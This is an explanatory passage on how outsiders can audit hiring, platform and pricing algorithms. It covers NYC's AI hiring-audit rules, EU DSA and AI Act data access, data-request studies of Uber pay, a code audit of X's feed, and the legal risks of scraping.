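These low numbers don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations:

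- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose a recruiter gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight. The employer could conclude that it doesn't need an audit, even if the score has a large effect on who gets the job. The employer decides this itself and doesn't have to publish its reasons, so an outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether it has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

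#### What missing information about race can hide

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. An audit with many small groups can easily produce a low ratio by chance, so this doesn't mean that 53% of the tools were discriminatory.

Missing data could also make a tool look fairer than it is. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, a group's true selection rate must lie between

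selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x),

where "selected" and "applied" count only the known members of the group.

Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't give their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 ÷ 300, or 0.30, and the impact ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 100 instead, the rate would be 190 ÷ 300, or 0.63, higher than for white applicants.

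Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, about 29 of the 100 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.79. Neither percentage estimates how many tools fall below 0.8, because both allow for the worst possible outcome among the missing applicants. But they show that many apparent passes depend on people the audit left out.

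Employers could narrow the range with little effort by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 45 of the 100, at most 55 could be Black applicants whom it rejected, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65.

#### Whose applicants the audit covers

The rules let an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Readers usually can't tell how much the employer contributed. Gerchick and colleagues found matching figures in audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and thought the figures probably came from the same analyses. A vendor's combined figures can hide disparities in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

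Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One audit used scores from a random number generator and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither could reveal much about how the tool treats applicants.

For tools that give scores, the impact ratio required by the rules compares the share of each group that scores above the median, though few employers would use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 120 men and 80 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

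Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to access the system and what evidence to collect. If the employer or its vendor resists, the auditor has no power under the law to demand more.

#### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law weakly. DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The state auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. They published these findings in December 2025, and the department accepted most of their recommendations, including one to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

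The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement may lead more employers to publish audits, but the department can't penalise an employer for pooling data or using the median, because the rules allow both.

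### Data from very large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, so researchers can use the DSA to study how these platforms distribute job ads, but not to examine an employer's own screening software or a typical insurer's prices.

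Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access. For both, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination.

#### Public data

Under Article 40(12), platforms must give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and the number of likes. Researchers apply directly to the platform and don't need to work at a university. They could, for example, collect public job ads and compare the wording used for different audiences. They couldn't learn which users saw each ad, and errors like those in TikTok's research API can distort the counts.

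The European Commission has started to enforce this rule. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), the breaches concerned researchers' access to data, the archive of ads that X must keep, and the misleading design of its paid blue checkmark. Platforms can be fined for ignoring the rule, but the data they provide may still be incomplete.

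#### Internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters (Ireland, for many large platforms). If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it orders the platform to provide the data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a journalist or campaigner would need to work with one.

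Researchers have been able to apply under the detailed rules since 29 October 2025. In principle, a researcher could ask Meta how often it showed particular job ads to men and to women in an EU country. She would get figures on real users that researchers can't get by buying test ads, and Meta couldn't limit her to questions it liked.

A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A researcher who wanted figures by race could therefore get nothing useful from a platform that had never recorded or estimated its users' race. Even when the platform has the data, the researcher depends on it to extract the right records.

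The article doesn't mention source code. Bekavac and Mayer argue that it doesn't rule code out, but a platform would probably resist such a request as a threat to its trade secrets. Regulators, by contrast, can require a platform to explain how its recommendation systems work, and the Commission can order access to the platform's databases and algorithms.

#### Yearly compliance audits

The DSA also requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok came out in late 2024. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how the auditors had checked compliance with the rules on recommendations, advertising to children, and targeting ads with sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion.

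The auditors followed a general professional standard whose methods come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, interviewing staff, watching procedures and repeating some of them. Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors tested similar obligations inconsistently and did little technical testing of how the algorithms behaved. Reading a company's policy against using sensitive data doesn't reveal whether its algorithm uses a proxy for that data.

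Company explanations can also be wrong, which can mislead auditors who rely on them. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing 34% of videos to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users. That would bring outside methods into an official audit and give the auditor some evidence beyond what the platform prepares, though the platform would still choose and pay the auditor.

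### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act will give regulators stronger powers over "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, target job ads, score people's credit, or price life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list, so the Act wouldn't help an auditor investigate the Italian birthplace surcharges.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, auditors can't count on companies having the documents and logs that the Act requires.

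Once the duties apply, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can obtain a system's documentation and the datasets its developer used to train and test it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also ask for documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether a system has broken discrimination law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

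Academics, journalists and campaigners have none of these powers. They can complain to a regulator, and they will be able to look up many high-risk systems in a public database, but neither gives them data to analyse. The Act also lets developers of hiring and credit software check their own compliance without hiring an independent assessor.

People affected by some high-risk decisions will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. An explanation might help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, but an auditor would need many people's results to measure a disparity.

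### Records that people request about themselves

People in the EU and UK have the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If enough people request their data and share it with researchers, the researchers can build a dataset from the company's records. The company can't refuse the requests just because it dislikes the purpose of the study.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the Uber study mentioned earlier, was one of the first large audits of an algorithm to do this. Researchers at Oxford University worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that requests data on behalf of gig workers. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. Each response from Uber typically contained 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and combine.

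They wanted to know how drivers' work had changed after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare. Under dynamic pricing, it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so its share varies from trip to trip. Drivers can't see what passengers pay, and Uber forbids them to ask.

#### What the records showed

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
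|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only time driving to and carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Amount left for Uber per hour on a trip, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' fuel, insurance or other costs. The figures for Uber's hourly amount compare January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024.

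An employment tribunal had counted Uber drivers' waiting time as work, but Uber does not. Drivers were spending more time waiting, so their pay fell by 14% if waiting is counted and by only 3% if it isn't. An audit that used Uber's definition would have missed most of the fall.

Uber had said that its average share remained stable, and the records supported this. But Uber can earn more even when its average share per trip stays the same. Suppose it used to take 25% of both a £10 fare and a £30 fare, or £10 in total, and now takes 15% of the £10 fare and 35% of the £30 fare. Its average share is still 25%, but it earns £12. The researchers found a similar pattern, with Uber taking a larger share of more expensive trips.

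Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked.

#### What the records left out

Uber's share is missing for the year from February 2022 because the files stopped showing what passengers had paid. They showed passengers' fares again when dynamic pricing started. The files also had no trip IDs, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time.

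The drivers volunteered, and people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to do so. They were also a small fraction of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time as the pricing, so the study can't establish how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay.

The study didn't test for discrimination, and its sample of about ten women, 4% of the drivers, would have been too small to measure a pay gap between the sexes. A fairness audit would need many more women and a record of each driver's location, hours and type of work.

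TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." The spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March, but a total for all drivers doesn't contradict a fall in hourly pay. Uber could test the researchers' findings by publishing hourly pay, with and without waiting time, for all its UK drivers. It has begun to show drivers its average weekly share of fares, but not its share of each trip. It subtracts passenger discounts and some fees from that weekly share, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the study's.

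#### Using the same right elsewhere

Rejected job applicants could ask an employer for their scores in the same way, and borrowers could ask a lender for the data behind a decision. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that someone subject to an automated credit decision is entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the company used their data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

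But each request covers only the person who makes it. To compare selection rates, an auditor would need enough applicants from each group, including people the employer accepted, who may have little reason to take part. The Oxford researchers also warn that getting companies to respond often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A small research team would probably need a partner like Worker Info Exchange.

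### Code that a company publishes

X has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for its "For You" feed, in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer studied the 2025 version in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which they completed in November 2026.

The release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so the researchers started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They also checked whether the feed's current code still used each part. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the tracing led to something X hadn't published.

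The code did show how X assembles the feed. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, uses a model to predict how a user will respond to each, combines the predictions into a score, and filters the results. It drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring. It can also reduce the scores of replies and of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. At the default settings, a reply from such an account keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

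The table shows why the researchers couldn't go from these mechanisms to conclusions about users.

| What the code shows | What X did not publish | What an auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking model knows whether an author has a paid checkmark | The model | Whether paying raises a post's score |
| Thirty weights determine how much each predicted response counts | The values X uses | Which responses X rewards |
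| X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam or low quality | The instructions, the model and the definitions of the labels | Whether Grok mislabels some groups' posts more often |
| Some "evergreen" posts can reach users by extra routes | How X selects them | Whose posts benefit |

The published code sets all 30 weights to zero. With those weights, every post would get the same score, so X must set other values when the system runs. The switch for Grok's labels is also off in the code, but X can turn it on without changing the release.

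Old code can also mislead an auditor. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer affect the feed, but some code from that period remains in the release. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in code that the 2025 feed doesn't use. If they hadn't checked whether that code was still in use, they would have reported those settings as missing from the current system.

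An outsider also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. In January 2026, X released a rewritten version in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse that version, so their findings may not describe the current feed.

The audit still helps auditors decide what to request. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to run a paired test in its own model, scoring matched posts with the checkmark on and off. An auditor could ask for a similar test of Grok's labels, using posts with the same meaning in standard English and African American English. Without the code, she might not have known that the labels existed.

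### The legal risks of collecting data from outside

Auditors who can't use these routes may have to scrape a website or create test accounts. In the United States, they are now unlikely to face criminal charges merely for breaking a website's terms of service. In 2021, a year after the ruling in Sandvig's case, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the Act.

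The Justice Department also said in 2022 that it would not bring charges over fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites if the only offence was breaking the terms of service. This policy covers many fairness audits, but the department can change it, and companies can still sue.

hiQ Labs, the company in the 2022 appeal, had won an early ruling that let it keep scraping LinkedIn's public pages, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. A court might be more lenient with a small academic audit than with a business like hiQ. Still, a researcher who agrees to a site's terms when creating an account takes a greater legal risk than one who visits only public pages.

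Companies can also stop an audit without suing. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads with data donated by volunteers, which cut off their access to the tools they needed.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a tester can sue under the Fair Housing Act if a landlord discriminates by giving her false information about whether a home is available, even if she never intended to rent it. The ruling doesn't give testers a general right to break a website's terms.

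In the EU, researchers who scrape personal data must comply with data-protection law even if the data is public. They need a legal basis for collecting it and must limit what they keep, although the law makes some allowances for research. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a website's terms can't remove that right.

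The DSA gives researchers further protection on very large platforms. One of the Commission's complaints against X was that its terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. This supports the view that these platforms can't impose a blanket ban on scraping by researchers who qualify under Article 40(12). The DSA doesn't protect someone who scrapes a smaller company's website.

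EU law gives auditors no general right to create test accounts. A 2013 directive on cybercrime states in its introduction that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, but national laws differ and a company may still have a civil claim. An Italian researcher who enters invented drivers on an insurer's quote page would therefore get little help from the EU's rules on research access. She could reduce her legal risk by using no real person's details, spacing out her queries and asking her university's lawyers to review the plan first.
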